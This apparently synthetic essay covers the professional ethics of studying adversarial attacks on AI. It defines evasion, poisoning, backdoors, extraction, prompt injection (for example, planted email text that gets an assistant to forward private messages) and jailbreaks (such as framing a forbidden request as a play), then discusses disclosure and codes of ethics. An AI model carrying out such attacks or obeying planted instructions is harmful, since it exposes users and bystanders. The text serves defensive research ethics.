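# Professional ethics for developers and security practitioners dealing with adversarial attacks on AI

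## Adversarial attacks on AI and the people who have duties about them

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it misbehave or leak information through its inputs, training data or answers to queries. Examples include a sticker that makes a car's camera misread a road sign and an email with hidden text that an AI assistant mistakes for an instruction. Stealing a password from an engineer at an AI company is ordinary computer crime rather than an adversarial attack.

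Defending AI systems requires attacking them to find out how they fail. Academic researchers, company test teams and independent security practitioners all do this, and what they find could help a developer repair a system or a criminal exploit it. Professional ethics in this field concerns what they owe each other and everyone an attack could hurt. It covers whether to run a study at all, whose permission to get, whom to tell, and what to publish and when.

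### Five kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is meant to give the field a common vocabulary. It sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goal: to make a system unavailable, to make it produce wrong results, to get private information out of it or, with models that generate text and images, to obtain output that the owner has restricted.

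Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Researchers have made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, an attack that could endanger people on the road. Real cases can be much cruder. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks that US state workforce agencies relied on. Some people wore masks and others used pictures of somebody else to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. This kind of fraud costs the public money and may also harm the people whose pictures are used.

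Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the model misbehaves later. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that kept learning from the people who talked to it, and took it down within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages. Vassilev and colleagues give Tay as their first example of real-world poisoning, but Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, regard the episode as non-adversarial from a machine-learning standpoint, since ordinary people did it by hand. It counts as adversarial if the definition depends on intent. A less noticeable form of poisoning is the backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Backdoors can survive when another company trains the model further, so the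 people they hurt may be customers of a firm that did nothing wrong.

In an extraction attack, the attacker uses a model's answers to recover its parameters or its training data. For example, an attacker gives a language model the opening words of a text about a private person, and the model completes it with that person's phone number. That person may never have used the model or known that it existed. Sometimes learning that a person's data was in the training set is enough to expose private information. If the data came from patients in a study of a rare disease, it reveals that they have the disease. Extraction can also harm developers, because their models' parameters are often trade secrets.

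Prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. An attacker plants text in material that the system will read, and the system follows it as an instruction. If the system is an email assistant, the planted text might get it to forward the user's private messages to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for instructions that the user types in. The victims are usually the user, who did nothing but receive an email, and anyone who ever wrote to that user in confidence. The attack can do more harm when the assistant can run code or spend money.

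A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For instance, a user might present a forbidden request as a scene in a play, and the model supplies what it would otherwise have refused. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the person harmed is someone outside the conversation, such as the target of harassing messages the model helped to write.

### Who is involved, and what they are arguing about

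Suppose a hospital rents a language model from an AI company and uses it to run a chatbot that sorts patients by urgency. The AI company is the developer because it trained the model, the hospital is the deployer, and the patients who type in their symptoms are the users. Others involved are the people whose forum posts or medical questions the developer collected years ago as training data, and bystanders, such as a patient who waits three hours longer because somebody else manipulated the chatbot to get a higher priority. The finder is whoever discovers that this manipulation is possible, who might be a university researcher or a nurse.

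These parties have very different powers. Only the developer can retrain the model, and only the hospital can switch the chatbot off or limit the records it can reach. The finder may be the only one who knows that anything is wrong. The remaining parties can do very little, which is why most of the duties are owed to them. With generative AI, the work is often divided further. Vassilev and colleagues point out that separate organisations may collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application, so it's easy for each to think that a problem is another's responsibility.

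They also need terms for what they find. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines a *flaw* as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a written or unwritten policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. An *incident* is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. *Vulnerability* is narrower than flaw. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security and legal experts, uses the standard definition from software security, which is worded almost the same as the definition of a flaw but covers only violations of a security policy.

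People disagree about which flaws in an AI system count as vulnerabilities. If a hospital's chatbot can be tricked into showing one patient another's records, everyone will agree that it has a vulnerability. If a jailbreak gets it to recommend a dangerous dose, that is also a flaw, but a security team may not call it a vulnerability because nobody broke into anything. It becomes an incident when a patient takes the dose. Companies draw the line differently. Longpre and colleagues found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme, and sends reports about harmful content elsewhere. Even in security, it can be unclear what counts as an attack. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera. That person may be trying to avoid recognition or may just be shielding their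 eyes from the sun.

### How software security handles a discovery

Practitioners have a settled routine for vulnerabilities in ordinary software, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The finder first tells those who can fix the problem, and the public learns about it later, on an agreed date. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such cases since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* explains the delay by noting that public knowledge of a vulnerability can help attackers if the people running the software cannot protect themselves yet.

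CERT/CC divides the process into six phases. For a bug in the software of a home router they would go like this:

1. **Discovery.** A finder notices that a certain message lets an outsider take control of the router.
2. **Reporting.** The finder privately tells the manufacturer, or a third-party coordinator such as CERT/CC if need be.
3. **Validation and prioritization.** The manufacturer's analysts check that the report is accurate and decide how urgent it is compared with the others on their desk.
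4. **Remediation.** The manufacturer develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch.
5. **Public awareness.** The manufacturer, often together with the finder or the coordinator, publishes an advisory: a notice that describes the vulnerability, lists the affected products and tells owners what to do.
6. **Deployment.** Owners install the patch.

The embargo is the period between the private report and the advisory. CERT/CC allows that phases may occur out of order or recur, for example when several recipients of a report each have to validate it. *CVD in a Nutshell*, also from CERT/CC, shows communication among the reporter, vendor, coordinator and deployer, with the public receiving what they publish. That public includes bystanders and people whose information is in training data. Nobody consults them during the embargo, so those four parties have to keep their interests in mind.

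### Where models don't fit the routine

The router case goes smoothly because a fix exists, the manufacturer can reproduce the fault, one manufacturer is responsible for it, and the fixed version can replace the faulty copies. Each of these conditions is harder to meet with AI models.

A programmer can rewrite a faulty line in the router's code, but a model has no single line to fix. Musser and colleagues trace its vulnerabilities to a complex interaction between training data and training algorithm, so a repair may mean retraining the model, possibly at great expense and with worse performance on ordinary inputs, and sometimes no repair is feasible. Vassilev and colleagues describe one research team that circumvented 13 proposed defences. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it, even if safety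 training has made the behaviour rarer.

Someone who finds a router bug waits for the patch and then publishes. A flaw in an AI model may never be completely patched, so an embargo that lasts until the patch could last forever. Meanwhile, Musser and colleagues expect that companies will more often leave systems with known vulnerabilities online and try to limit the damage.

I would not call that hopeless, and neither would most practitioners.

 

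CERT/CC's remediation phase already allows fixes other than a patch. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies can manage the risk through the design of the system around the model and don't need a hardened model, which they estimate takes 100 to over 1,000 times the usual computation to train. The hospital can stop its chatbot from reading records it doesn't need, even though it can't make the chatbot immune to prompt injection.

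Chance also makes attacks on language models hard to validate. The models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next. Suppose an attack works once in 50 tries on average, and the tries are independent. An analyst who runs it ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing and closing the report as invalid, while an attacker who runs it 200 times has about a 98% chance of getting through at least once. A second person therefore can't count on following the finder's steps and getting a yes or a no, as validation normally requires. Checking a remedy is difficult too, because the analyst would need about 150 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate had dropped below one in 50. Ordinary software also has intermittent bugs, but they are a minor problem there. With language models, a report isn't very useful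 to the developer without a success rate and a number of attempts. The model may also change during the embargo, since some organisations retrain their models continually, and an attack on last month's version may not work on this month's.

The assumption of a single responsible vendor fails when an attack transfers, meaning that it also works on models other than the one it was developed on. Vassilev and colleagues report that some jailbreaks transfer, and that attackers can therefore develop them on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and then use them against a closed commercial one. A similar problem arises in software security when many products contain the same faulty library, but the library's maintainer can patch it once for everybody. Two rival language models may share a weakness without sharing any component, so each developer has to find its own defence,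 on its own schedule, and the first to announce one may alert attackers to the weakness in other models. The finder often can't tell who is affected without testing other companies' systems. And as Longpre and colleagues complain, recipients don't pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify every developer separately.

Released weights complicate the last phase, deployment. A developer that hosts its own model can change it overnight for every user, but one that has published the weights can only release a better version and cannot recall the old one. Router owners often neglect updates too, but the owner of a vulnerable router is the likely victim of an attack and so has good reason to install the patch once the advisory comes out. The same is true of a business that runs an open-weight assistant and fears prompt injection. Someone who downloaded the model in order to jailbreak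 it has no such reason, and will keep the flawed copy or retrain it to remove its refusals. For flaws of that kind, an advisory protects nobody who runs the model, so publishing it needs another justification, such as warning the people whom the misuse would harm or informing the next decision about whether to release a model.

### Codes, policies, standards and laws

Several kinds of rules apply here, and people in the field tend to confuse them. Asking who issued a rule and what happens to someone who breaks it helps tell them apart. For example, the finder in the hospital case might have pulled up a real patient's record while testing the chatbot and kept a copy.

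Professional societies issue codes of ethics. A society can reprimand or expel a finder who is a member, but its code has at most moral authority over anyone else. The developer or the hospital sets company policy, which binds employees through their contracts and outsiders through terms of service or the rules of a bug bounty (a programme that pays for reports). A finder who breaches it can lose a job, an account or a reward, and may face a civil claim. Standards bodies issue technical standards, such as ISO/IEC 30111, the international standard on handling vulnerabilities, from which CERT/CC adapted its phases. Ignoring a standard carries no penalty unless a contract or a regulator demands compliance. NIST's guidance is weaker still, as Vassilev and colleagues state that theirs is voluntary and lacks the force of law.

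Legislatures make laws, and courts and regulators enforce them with fines, damages or prison, whether or not the finder agreed to them. Laws can also create duties for developers. Longpre and colleagues point to Article 73 of the EU's AI Act as an early case of mandatory incident reporting. The law and a developer's policy can conflict. The policy might allow the finder's test while privacy law forbids keeping a patient's record, and the developer can't waive the patient's rights.

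## What existing codes of ethics require

A finder who wants professional guidance can start with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing researchers and practitioners. ACM (2018) adopted the current version in June 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release, and appears not to have revised it since. The code has one sentence about machine learning and none about adversarial attacks. It applies not only to ACM's members but to "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way", which might include a nurse who discovers that patients can manipulate the hospital's chatbot. Other societies have borrowed from the code, including the Association for Information Systems (AIS), which adapted its own code from ACM's.

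### Six principles of the ACM Code

Principle 1.2 of the ACM code is "Avoid harm." It defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones, and its examples include injury, disclosure of information and damage to property. Professionals must consider everyone their decisions affect, minimize all harm and repair any they didn't intend. They must also report signs of risk in a system, which gives finders a basic duty to tell someone what they found, but they must assess the risk carefully first because a misguided report can also do harm.

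The same principle allows intentional harm if those responsible make sure that it is ethically justified, which matters to anyone who attacks systems on purpose. Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, objects that people may then approve the harm they are about to cause. By contrast, a university researcher whose study puts participants at more than minimal risk needs approval from a review board. Becker also wants a proportionality test, so that the good has to outweigh the harm. The third draft was weaker than the final text, because it required people to minimise only unintended harm. Becker pointed out that this would have given a bomb's designers no reason to prefer a device that disables electronics to a hydrogen bomb. The final text covers all harm, but it requires neither outside approval nor a proportionality test. Suppose a red team knocks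 out a hospital's chatbot for an hour to learn whether an attacker could do it for a week. Principle 1.2 requires the team to keep the outage short and be able to justify it, but doesn't help them decide whether what they would learn is worth an hour's outage.

Principle 1.6, on privacy, applies to both the developer of a model and the finder who extracts data from it. Personal information gathered for one purpose shouldn't be used for another without the person's consent, so a developer who trains a model on patients' forum posts may breach the principle even if nobody attacks the model. ACM also asks professionals to prevent re-identification, protect data from unauthorised access and accidental disclosure, collect as little as necessary and decide when to dispose of it. A finder who gets a model to reveal a stranger's phone number has also collected personal information. The natural reading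 is that she should stop extracting data once she can prove the flaw and delete what she doesn't need.

Under principle 2.5 of the ACM code, which covers evaluating systems and their risks, professionals should take "extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate risks in machine learning systems. They must frequently reassess any system whose future risks can't be reliably predicted while it is in use, or not deploy it at all. Since nobody can predict the next jailbreak, a developer who takes this literally has to keep testing a language model for as long as people use it. Professionals must also tell "appropriate parties", whom ACM does not identify, about any issue that might result in major risk.

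Under 2.8, professionals need a reasonable belief that the owner would authorise their access to a system, or a compelling belief that it is consistent with the public good. It isn't enough that the system is open to the public. ACM illustrates the public-good exception with a fictional web host, Rogue Services, which shelters criminal networks and ignores every request to remove them. A team of security companies and government organisations builds a worm to destroy the malicious services. ACM considers this consistent with 2.8, so long as other approaches have failed and the team takes precautions to protect Rogue's innocent customers. In a similar real incident in 2008, the host's internet provider cut its connection instead. Because ACM's example is a last resort against organised crime, the exception is weak justification for a researcher who wants to test somebody's chatbot without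 permission.

Principles 2.9 and 3.7 apply mainly to developers and deployers. Under 2.9, they must secure their systems against misuse, modification and denial of service, keep monitoring and patching them, arrange for vulnerability reporting and ensure that people affected by data breaches are notified. ACM adds that where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to implement the system. Principle 3.7 gives leaders extra duties once a system becomes part of society's infrastructure, as a hospital's triage chatbot might. It also gives computing professionals a duty to ensure that appropriate standards of care are developed where none exist. This duty is especially relevant to adversarial attacks on AI, where nobody has settled, for example, how many failed attempts should count as proof that a jailbreak no longer works.

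### Codes for engineers and security practitioners

ACM and the IEEE Computer Society also have a joint code from 1999, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*. Clause 1.03 allows engineers to approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and passes appropriate tests, among other conditions. A language model that will always have some jailbreak can't be absolutely safe, so whoever approves it has to read the clause as "safe enough for this use". That standard is easier to meet for a chatbot that recommends films than for one that triages patients. Clause 1.04 requires engineers to disclose actual or potential dangers to "appropriate persons or authorities". Clause 5.12 forbids managers from punishing anyone for expressing ethical concerns, which would matter to a tester who reports a flaw the week before a launch.

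IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, requires its members to promptly disclose any factors that might endanger the public. IEEE Spectrum reports that a later revision added commitments to protect other people's privacy and not to engage in harassment. The requirement for prompt disclosure is in tension with an embargo. A member can reconcile the two by telling the manufacturer at once and the public later, but that is an interpretation, since IEEE doesn't specify who must be told.

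Codes written for security work are mostly shorter. *Practical Cybersecurity Ethics* (Flechais and Chalhoub, 2023) reproduces the six duties of the Information Systems Security Association, including one to refrain from activities that might damage an employer's reputation. Taken literally, this duty would forbid an employee from publishing an embarrassing flaw in the company's model even after the company had ignored it for a year. The UK Cyber Security Council bases its code on integrity, professionalism and credibility, and has published 16 accompanying case studies. ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, has four broad canons that begin with protecting society and end with advancing the profession.

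The ethics guidelines for incident responders from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) are the closest fit. They include separate duties of authorisation, confidentiality, evidence-based reasoning and coordinated vulnerability disclosure. When every available action would breach at least one duty, FIRST advises responders to consider how each action would affect the people concerned and to choose the one that infringes the guidelines least.

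Because there are so many codes, a practitioner may be subject to several at once. In *Ethical Standards for Information Systems Professionals*, Ribeiro and Varajão (2022) examined how the codes in their field had changed over 30 years and concluded that the field still needs a unified code.

### What the clauses cover

The table compares the five kinds of attack with the ACM Code, which covers security in more detail than the other texts. "In words" means an ordinary reader would recognise the attack or its harm in the clause. "By interpretation" means the reader has to stretch a term such as "access" or "breach" to cover the attack.

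| Attack | Covered in words | Covered only by interpretation | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Care over risks in machine learning (2.5) | Whether fooling a camera from outside is misuse of the system (2.9) | How much resistance to attack is enough before release |
| Poisoning | Securing resources against modification (2.9) | Whether planting false text on one's own website, for a developer to collect, is unauthorised access (2.8) | Which company must warn firms that trained a poisoned model further |
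| Extraction | Protecting personal data (1.6); respecting trade secrets (1.5) | Whether a model that recites its training data has had a data breach (2.9) | How many records a finder may extract as proof |
| Prompt injection | Securing resources against intentional misuse (2.9) | Whether the author of the planted text has "accessed" the assistant that obeys it (2.8) | How developer and deployer divide the responsibility |
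| Jailbreak | Predictable misuse as a reason not to implement a system (2.9) | Whether a permitted user who breaks the rules lacks authorisation (2.8) | In what order to tell rival developers whose models share the weakness |

Under the Code, developers have clearer duties than finders do. The Code also fits poisoning and extraction better than the other attacks, because they resemble tampering and theft, which have concerned computing professionals for decades. Much of the interpretation concerns 2.8, which assumes a line between people inside a system and people outside it. But someone who jailbreaks a public chatbot was already allowed to use it, and someone who plants an instruction in an email may never interact with the assistant directly.

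### Questions the clauses leave to the reader

Suppose a company's terms of use forbid anyone to probe its public chatbot for weaknesses, and a researcher with an ordinary account does it anyway. Principle 2.3 requires professionals to follow existing rules, but ACM defines these as laws and the policies of organisations to which the professional belongs, and she doesn't belong to the company. But she accepted the terms when she opened the account, and under 1.3 professionals should honour their commitments. Her best argument is that 2.8 gives organisations a right to restrict access only if the restrictions are consistent with the Code's other principles, and a ban on all safety testing arguably isn't. ACM also suggests that people try existing channels before they break a rule, so she should probably ask for permission first. Even if she is ethically justified, she may be breaking the law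 on unauthorised access.

The phrase "appropriate parties" is vague when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. It presumably covers every developer whose model is vulnerable, but it does not specify whether the finder should tell them all on the same day, or what to do about one that is likely to announce the flaw early. If the finder learned of the jailbreak under a confidentiality agreement with one developer, principle 1.7 may forbid disclosing it to the others. FIRST's duty of coordinated disclosure at least relies on an established practice, though it fits this case badly.

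None of these codes specifies how long an embargo should last. A number of days belongs in a disclosure policy, which its owner can easily change. The lack of guidance on what the length should depend on is more of a problem. Someone who finds a flaw might reasonably consider how soon an attacker is likely to find it too, whether the developer is making progress, and whether users could protect themselves if they knew. The principle "avoid harm" supports considering all of these, but a developer could also use it to justify an indefinite embargo.

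The ACM Code offers some guidance on flaws that have no fix. Principles 2.5 and 2.9 point towards constant reassessment or withdrawal, and under 3.6 leaders should warn users about the risks of staying with an unsupported system. Read strictly, these principles would keep most language models off the market, because some misuse of the models is predictable and unavoidable. But ACM wrote only that leaving a system unbuilt "may be" the best option, so a developer can instead weigh the system's usefulness and try to limit the damage. This guidance is little help to the person who finds a flaw, because she can't withdraw the system. A developer that has released the model's weights can't withdraw it either.

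No clause covers publishing attack code, but one of ACM's fictional cases comes close. A medical researcher called Quinn has built a tool that links anonymised genetic and clinical data with social media posts, and wants to release the source code so that others can check it. ACM warns that strangers could use the tool to identify patients. It advises Quinn's team to consult their ethics board again and to consider giving the code only to people who ask for it and accept restrictions. The owner of a program that generates jailbreaks could follow the same reasoning. But under clause 2.7, professionals should share technical knowledge with the public, including knowledge of vulnerabilities, and others can't verify an attack they aren't allowed to see.

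### A printed patch on a traffic sign

A hypothetical case shows how the clauses work together. A university team finds a printable pattern that, when stuck to a stop sign, makes the sign-reading camera in a popular car detect a speed limit sign instead. The cars are already on the road, and anyone with a printer could copy the pattern.

So far the team has tried the patch only on a laboratory copy of the classifier. Since 1.2 requires careful assessment before a report, they want to test it on a real car. Sticking the patch on a public sign would endanger strangers, so they use their own car on a closed track. If the camera records passers-by, they should keep no more of the footage than they need (1.6). Because they own the car, they can reasonably believe that they may drive it past a sign (2.8). Copying the classifier out of the car to design a stronger patch is more doubtful, because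 it may breach a software licence that 1.5 requires them to respect.

Once the patch works on the track, principles 1.2 and 2.5 of the ACM code, clause 1.04 of the software engineers' code and IEEE's duty of prompt disclosure all require a report. The manufacturer is the obvious recipient, perhaps along with the road-safety regulator. Under principle 2.9, the manufacturer then has to work on a remedy.

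Suppose the company replies that a new classifier will take 18 months and asks the team to keep quiet until then. Principle 2.7 supports telling the public, because drivers who know about the weakness can watch the road more carefully. Principle 1.2 supports keeping at least the details secret, because publishing them would teach pranksters how to make cars run stop signs. The ACM code makes the public good paramount, but that doesn't settle the conflict, because both arguments already appeal to the public good.

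If the team were bound by a confidentiality agreement, 1.7 would allow them to reveal confidential information only if it is evidence of a violation of the law, an organisation's regulations or the Code, and then only to appropriate authorities. A weak classifier isn't a violation in itself, but leaving it on the road for 18 months without warning anyone might be, in which case the team could go to the regulator but not to a newspaper. However, Principle 1.2 allows whistle-blowing when leaders fail to act on a risk, and doesn't limit it to the authorities.

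The manufacturer also faces a dilemma. It could switch off sign reading until the new classifier is ready, in line with 2.9. But drivers who rely on the speed warnings would suddenly lose them, and under 3.6 leaders should take care when removing features people depend on. If malicious stickers are rare and missed speed limits are common, switching the feature off could cause more deaths than it prevents.

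A sensible compromise would be to tell drivers that the camera can misread altered signs, give the pattern to the manufacturer and the regulator, and leave it out of the published paper. This is close to ACM's advice to Quinn. Another careful reader might cite the same principles to justify keeping everything secret for 18 months, or publishing it all after three months.

### Whether AI needs rules of its own

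ACM considered rules for particular technologies and rejected them. Members had asked for explicit principles on AI and cyber security and for clear definitions of terms such as "harm". The task force that drafted the 2018 Code replied in Communications of the ACM that duties in particular technologies are "derivable from the general principles". For example, it used Principle 2.5 to derive a duty for people in AI to analyse the possible effects of self-mutating code in advance. It decided against detailed definitions because they would make the Code more like an algorithm. It didn't want that because social values change and professionals have a duty to maintain their own skill in ethical reflection. It also argued that supporting materials are far easier to change than the Code.

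There is a strong practical reason for codes of ethics to avoid detailed rules on attacks. Rules written in 2018 would probably have been about image classifiers, and would have been little use to someone who discovered a prompt injection in 2023. ACM and IEEE-CS similarly say that their code for software engineers is not a "simple ethical algorithm".

Practitioners who apply the principles are less satisfied. Flechais and Chalhoub interviewed 15 security professionals and argue that existing codes are too broad for the dilemmas of particular kinds of work. A freelance ethical hacker told them that she might come across a crime in a client's system. Reporting it could breach her confidentiality agreement, keeping quiet could make her complicit, and what she should do would depend on the country. Other interviewees found it hard to disclose a risk without making users needlessly anxious. Fifteen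 people can't represent the whole profession, but the complaint is common. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, cites earlier research that found that such codes lack actionable guidance.

If the duties can be derived, careful readers should derive the same ones. In the traffic-sign case, they would agree about reporting to the manufacturer but disagree about what to tell the public, so the task force is about half right. ACM also made an exception to its own policy when it added the sentence on machine learning to 2.5, though "extraordinary care" is too general to settle much. A general code can also be updated for new technology. The Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code of conduct in April 2026, partly in response to AI (ICE, 2026).

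Specific rules probably still belong outside the main code, in guidance like FIRST's, which a committee can revise without asking a whole profession to adopt new principles. ACM already has a Committee on Professional Ethics that helps interpret the Code. A few worked cases on jailbreaks and unfixable flaws would help finders more than another general clause.

### Whether reading a code changes decisions

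Better wording would achieve little if people ignored it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ACM Code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined being the new lead developer at a fictional company and, in each of 11 short scenarios, chose one of two actions or answered "unsure". In one scenario, the developer could either download data onto a personal drive to continue working at home or stay late at the office.

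The researchers told about half of the participants that the ACM Code was the backbone of the company's culture, showed them a short version and gave them access to the full text. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' responses did not differ to a statistically significant degree in any of the 11 scenarios, among either students or professionals.

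This evidence is weaker than it sounds. In the scenario about a responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the Code chose the more popular action, compared with 59% of those who didn't. For students the figures were 79% and 68%. Some gaps of this size will arise by chance across 11 scenarios. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap as large as the one among professionals, a study would need roughly 220 people in each group, and this one had about 50 in each. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was limited and that they measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

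A later, larger trial found no effect either. Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Codes of ethics in IT*, randomly assigned 225 IT students and professionals to a control group or to a multimedia presentation of the 2018 ACM Code. The two groups' answers to questions about ethical dilemmas did not measurably differ. The trial wasn't an exact replication, but two null results with different presentations make it unlikely that passively reading the Code has a large effect. Kluge Corrêa and colleagues suggest studying more active forms of exposure.

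McNamara and colleagues also found a hint that knowing about a real case might work better. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during official tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write such software, and the remaining students were significantly more willing to do it. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways too, so knowing the story may not explain the difference. Still, the result is a reason to teach finders and developers with cases of real attacks and to measure whether that helps.

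Codes have another use that neither experiment measured. ACM and IEEE-CS say that individuals and teams can appeal to their code, and that it helps define what nobody should ask of a software engineer. A tester whose manager tells her to leave a dangerous flaw out of a report may already know that this is wrong, but clause 1.04 lets her cite the code as well as her own conscience.

### Whom the codes protect

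Washington and Kuo (2020), in *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?*, argue that codes treat customers as though they were the whole of society. They analysed 15 codes on computing, data and AI, five from companies and ten from other organisations, mostly professional associations such as ACM. Words such as "consumer", "customer" and "client" appeared 122 times in the corporate codes and 27 times in the others, although the two sets were similar in length. One of the researchers also interviewed 30 community organisers and activists. An activist against caste oppression described how Twitter's chief executive had posed with a poster that the activist's group designed. When Hindu nationalists attacked the company over the photograph, its legal head apologised to those who were offended.

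Washington and Kuo conclude that technology exposes some groups to much more harm than others, and that a general duty to users does little to protect those groups. In the traffic-sign case, the drivers are the manufacturer's customers, but the pedestrian at the crossing is not. They also criticise the codes for not making clear who has the power to act. Some of the advice suits a consultant who can turn down a job, but many technologists work for organisations that control what they do.

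ACM's Code arguably addresses much of this already. Under principle 1.1, everyone is a stakeholder in computing, and the needs of the less advantaged should take priority when the interests of groups conflict. The task force took that rule from the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. ACM/IEEE-CS likewise ask engineers to analyse how their decisions will affect "the least empowered". Washington and Kuo's own count also favours the associations, whose codes contain about one consumer word in every 870, compared with one in every 166 for the companies. Their criticism is therefore much stronger against company principles than against ACM's.

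The rules that practitioners write for daily use may be narrower than either. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) reports on 40,079 files of instructions for AI coding agents, programs that write and change software for developers. About 39% of the files contained statements related to ethics. In a closer reading of 702 samples, the rules mostly concerned people involved in development rather than end users or society.

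If a model reveals a woman's phone number and she is poorly able to protect herself, she can claim priority under section 1.1 of the ACM Code. Section 1.4 calls for a way for people to have grievances put right. But she can't use either section during a disclosure embargo she doesn't know about, and no clause requires anyone to consult people in her position.

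## Deciding whether an attack or a defence is justified

Under the codes, a team that attacks a model must avoid harm and justify any harm that remains. To decide whether to go ahead, it needs a procedure. Security researchers have developed one that starts with the people codes tend to neglect, such as a stranger whose phone number is in the training data.

### A procedure for deciding

Suppose the developer of the hospital's chatbot trained it further on old patient messages, and a team suspects that it will recite them if someone asks in the right way. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, suggest a procedure for such cases called ethics modeling. The team lists everyone the decision could affect and what each of them has at stake. For every option, it then writes down the benefits and harms to each person and the rights that option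 would respect or violate. It does this twice, first assuming that no attacker appears and then assuming that one does. The list should include people whom the study affects only indirectly. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains the distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders for newcomers.

Doing nothing is also an option, and Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, point out that forgoing a study can do harm too. For the hospital, a short version of the list might look like this:

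| Who | The team attacks the live chatbot | The team attacks a private copy trained on invented messages | Nobody runs the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose messages are in the training data | The team reads their medical details | No exposure | A criminal may read them first |
| Patients using the chatbot now | Slow or wrong answers during the test | No effect | No effect |
| The hospital | Pays for the queries and investigates an apparent break-in | May have to share its set-up | Doesn't learn of the leak |
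| The team | Legal risk | More work and weaker evidence | Nothing to publish |

It is clearly better to run the study on the private copy, as long as the copy is similar enough to the real chatbot to show whether the real one leaks. If the copy is so different that it would never leak, the test does no harm but is useless, and it may give the hospital false reassurance.

A team can easily exaggerate the harm of doing nothing. Suppose it thinks there's a 30% chance that the leak exists and, if it does, a 50% chance that reporting it would get it fixed before anyone exploited it. The team can then expect its study to prevent 15% of the harm that an exploited leak would cause, and less if the hospital's own testers would have found the leak anyway. The figure is close to zero for another jailbreak of a model that many people already know how to jailbreak.

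USENIX, which runs one of the main security conferences, requires an ethics analysis with every paper under its 2026 guidelines, normally one based on stakeholders. It tells authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, and warns that an experiment whose benefits once outweighed its harms may no longer be worth repeating. USENIX also considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then advise others on how to avoid it.

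The team should decide in advance what would make it stop. In the hospital case, it might stop as soon as it sees one real patient's record, or if the chatbot slows down for other users. Someone who doesn't need the paper for a degree or a promotion should have the power to stop the work. The team also needs a list of people to contact if something goes wrong, so that nobody has to look up the hospital's night number while the chatbot is down.

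### The four Menlo principles

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) sets out the principles that security researchers most often cite. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work, which adapted the Belmont Report of 1979, a foundation of American rules on medical and behavioural experiments. It takes three principles from Belmont (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest.

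American research rules protect "human subjects", roughly the people researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they obtain. A team that attacks a model can easily believe it has no human subjects. Dittrich and colleagues also want researchers to ask whether their work could harm any humans, whether or not they are subjects.

Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves, and protecting those who can't. When a team tests an extraction attack on the chatbot, the patients haven't agreed to let the team read their messages, and the team can't ask them without finding out who they are. The team can still respect the patients by using invented messages, or by stopping at the first real one and deleting it.

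Beneficence requires the team to assess harms and benefits systematically and keep the probable harms small. Dittrich and colleagues accept some risk in research, but they weigh the risk to individuals against the benefit to society, so the team can't count its own publication as a benefit. To test whether a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a poison, the team could use a harmless question that the model also refuses. If only a dangerous question would work, the team can record whether the model complied and discard the answer.

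Under the principle of justice, researchers shouldn't choose targets for convenience. If a team attacks a small charity's chatbot because the charity has no lawyers, the charity bears a burden that a large developer could bear more easily. Researchers seem to forget this principle most often. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) found that 18 of 1,154 papers from the leading security conferences of 2024 mentioned fairness and equity, while 159 discussed balancing or reducing risks.

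Respect for law and public interest covers checking laws, contracts and terms of use before the study and being open about methods afterwards. If laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, Dittrich and colleagues expect researchers to have an ethical justification and accept the consequences. Having legal authorisation is separate from whether the study is worth doing.

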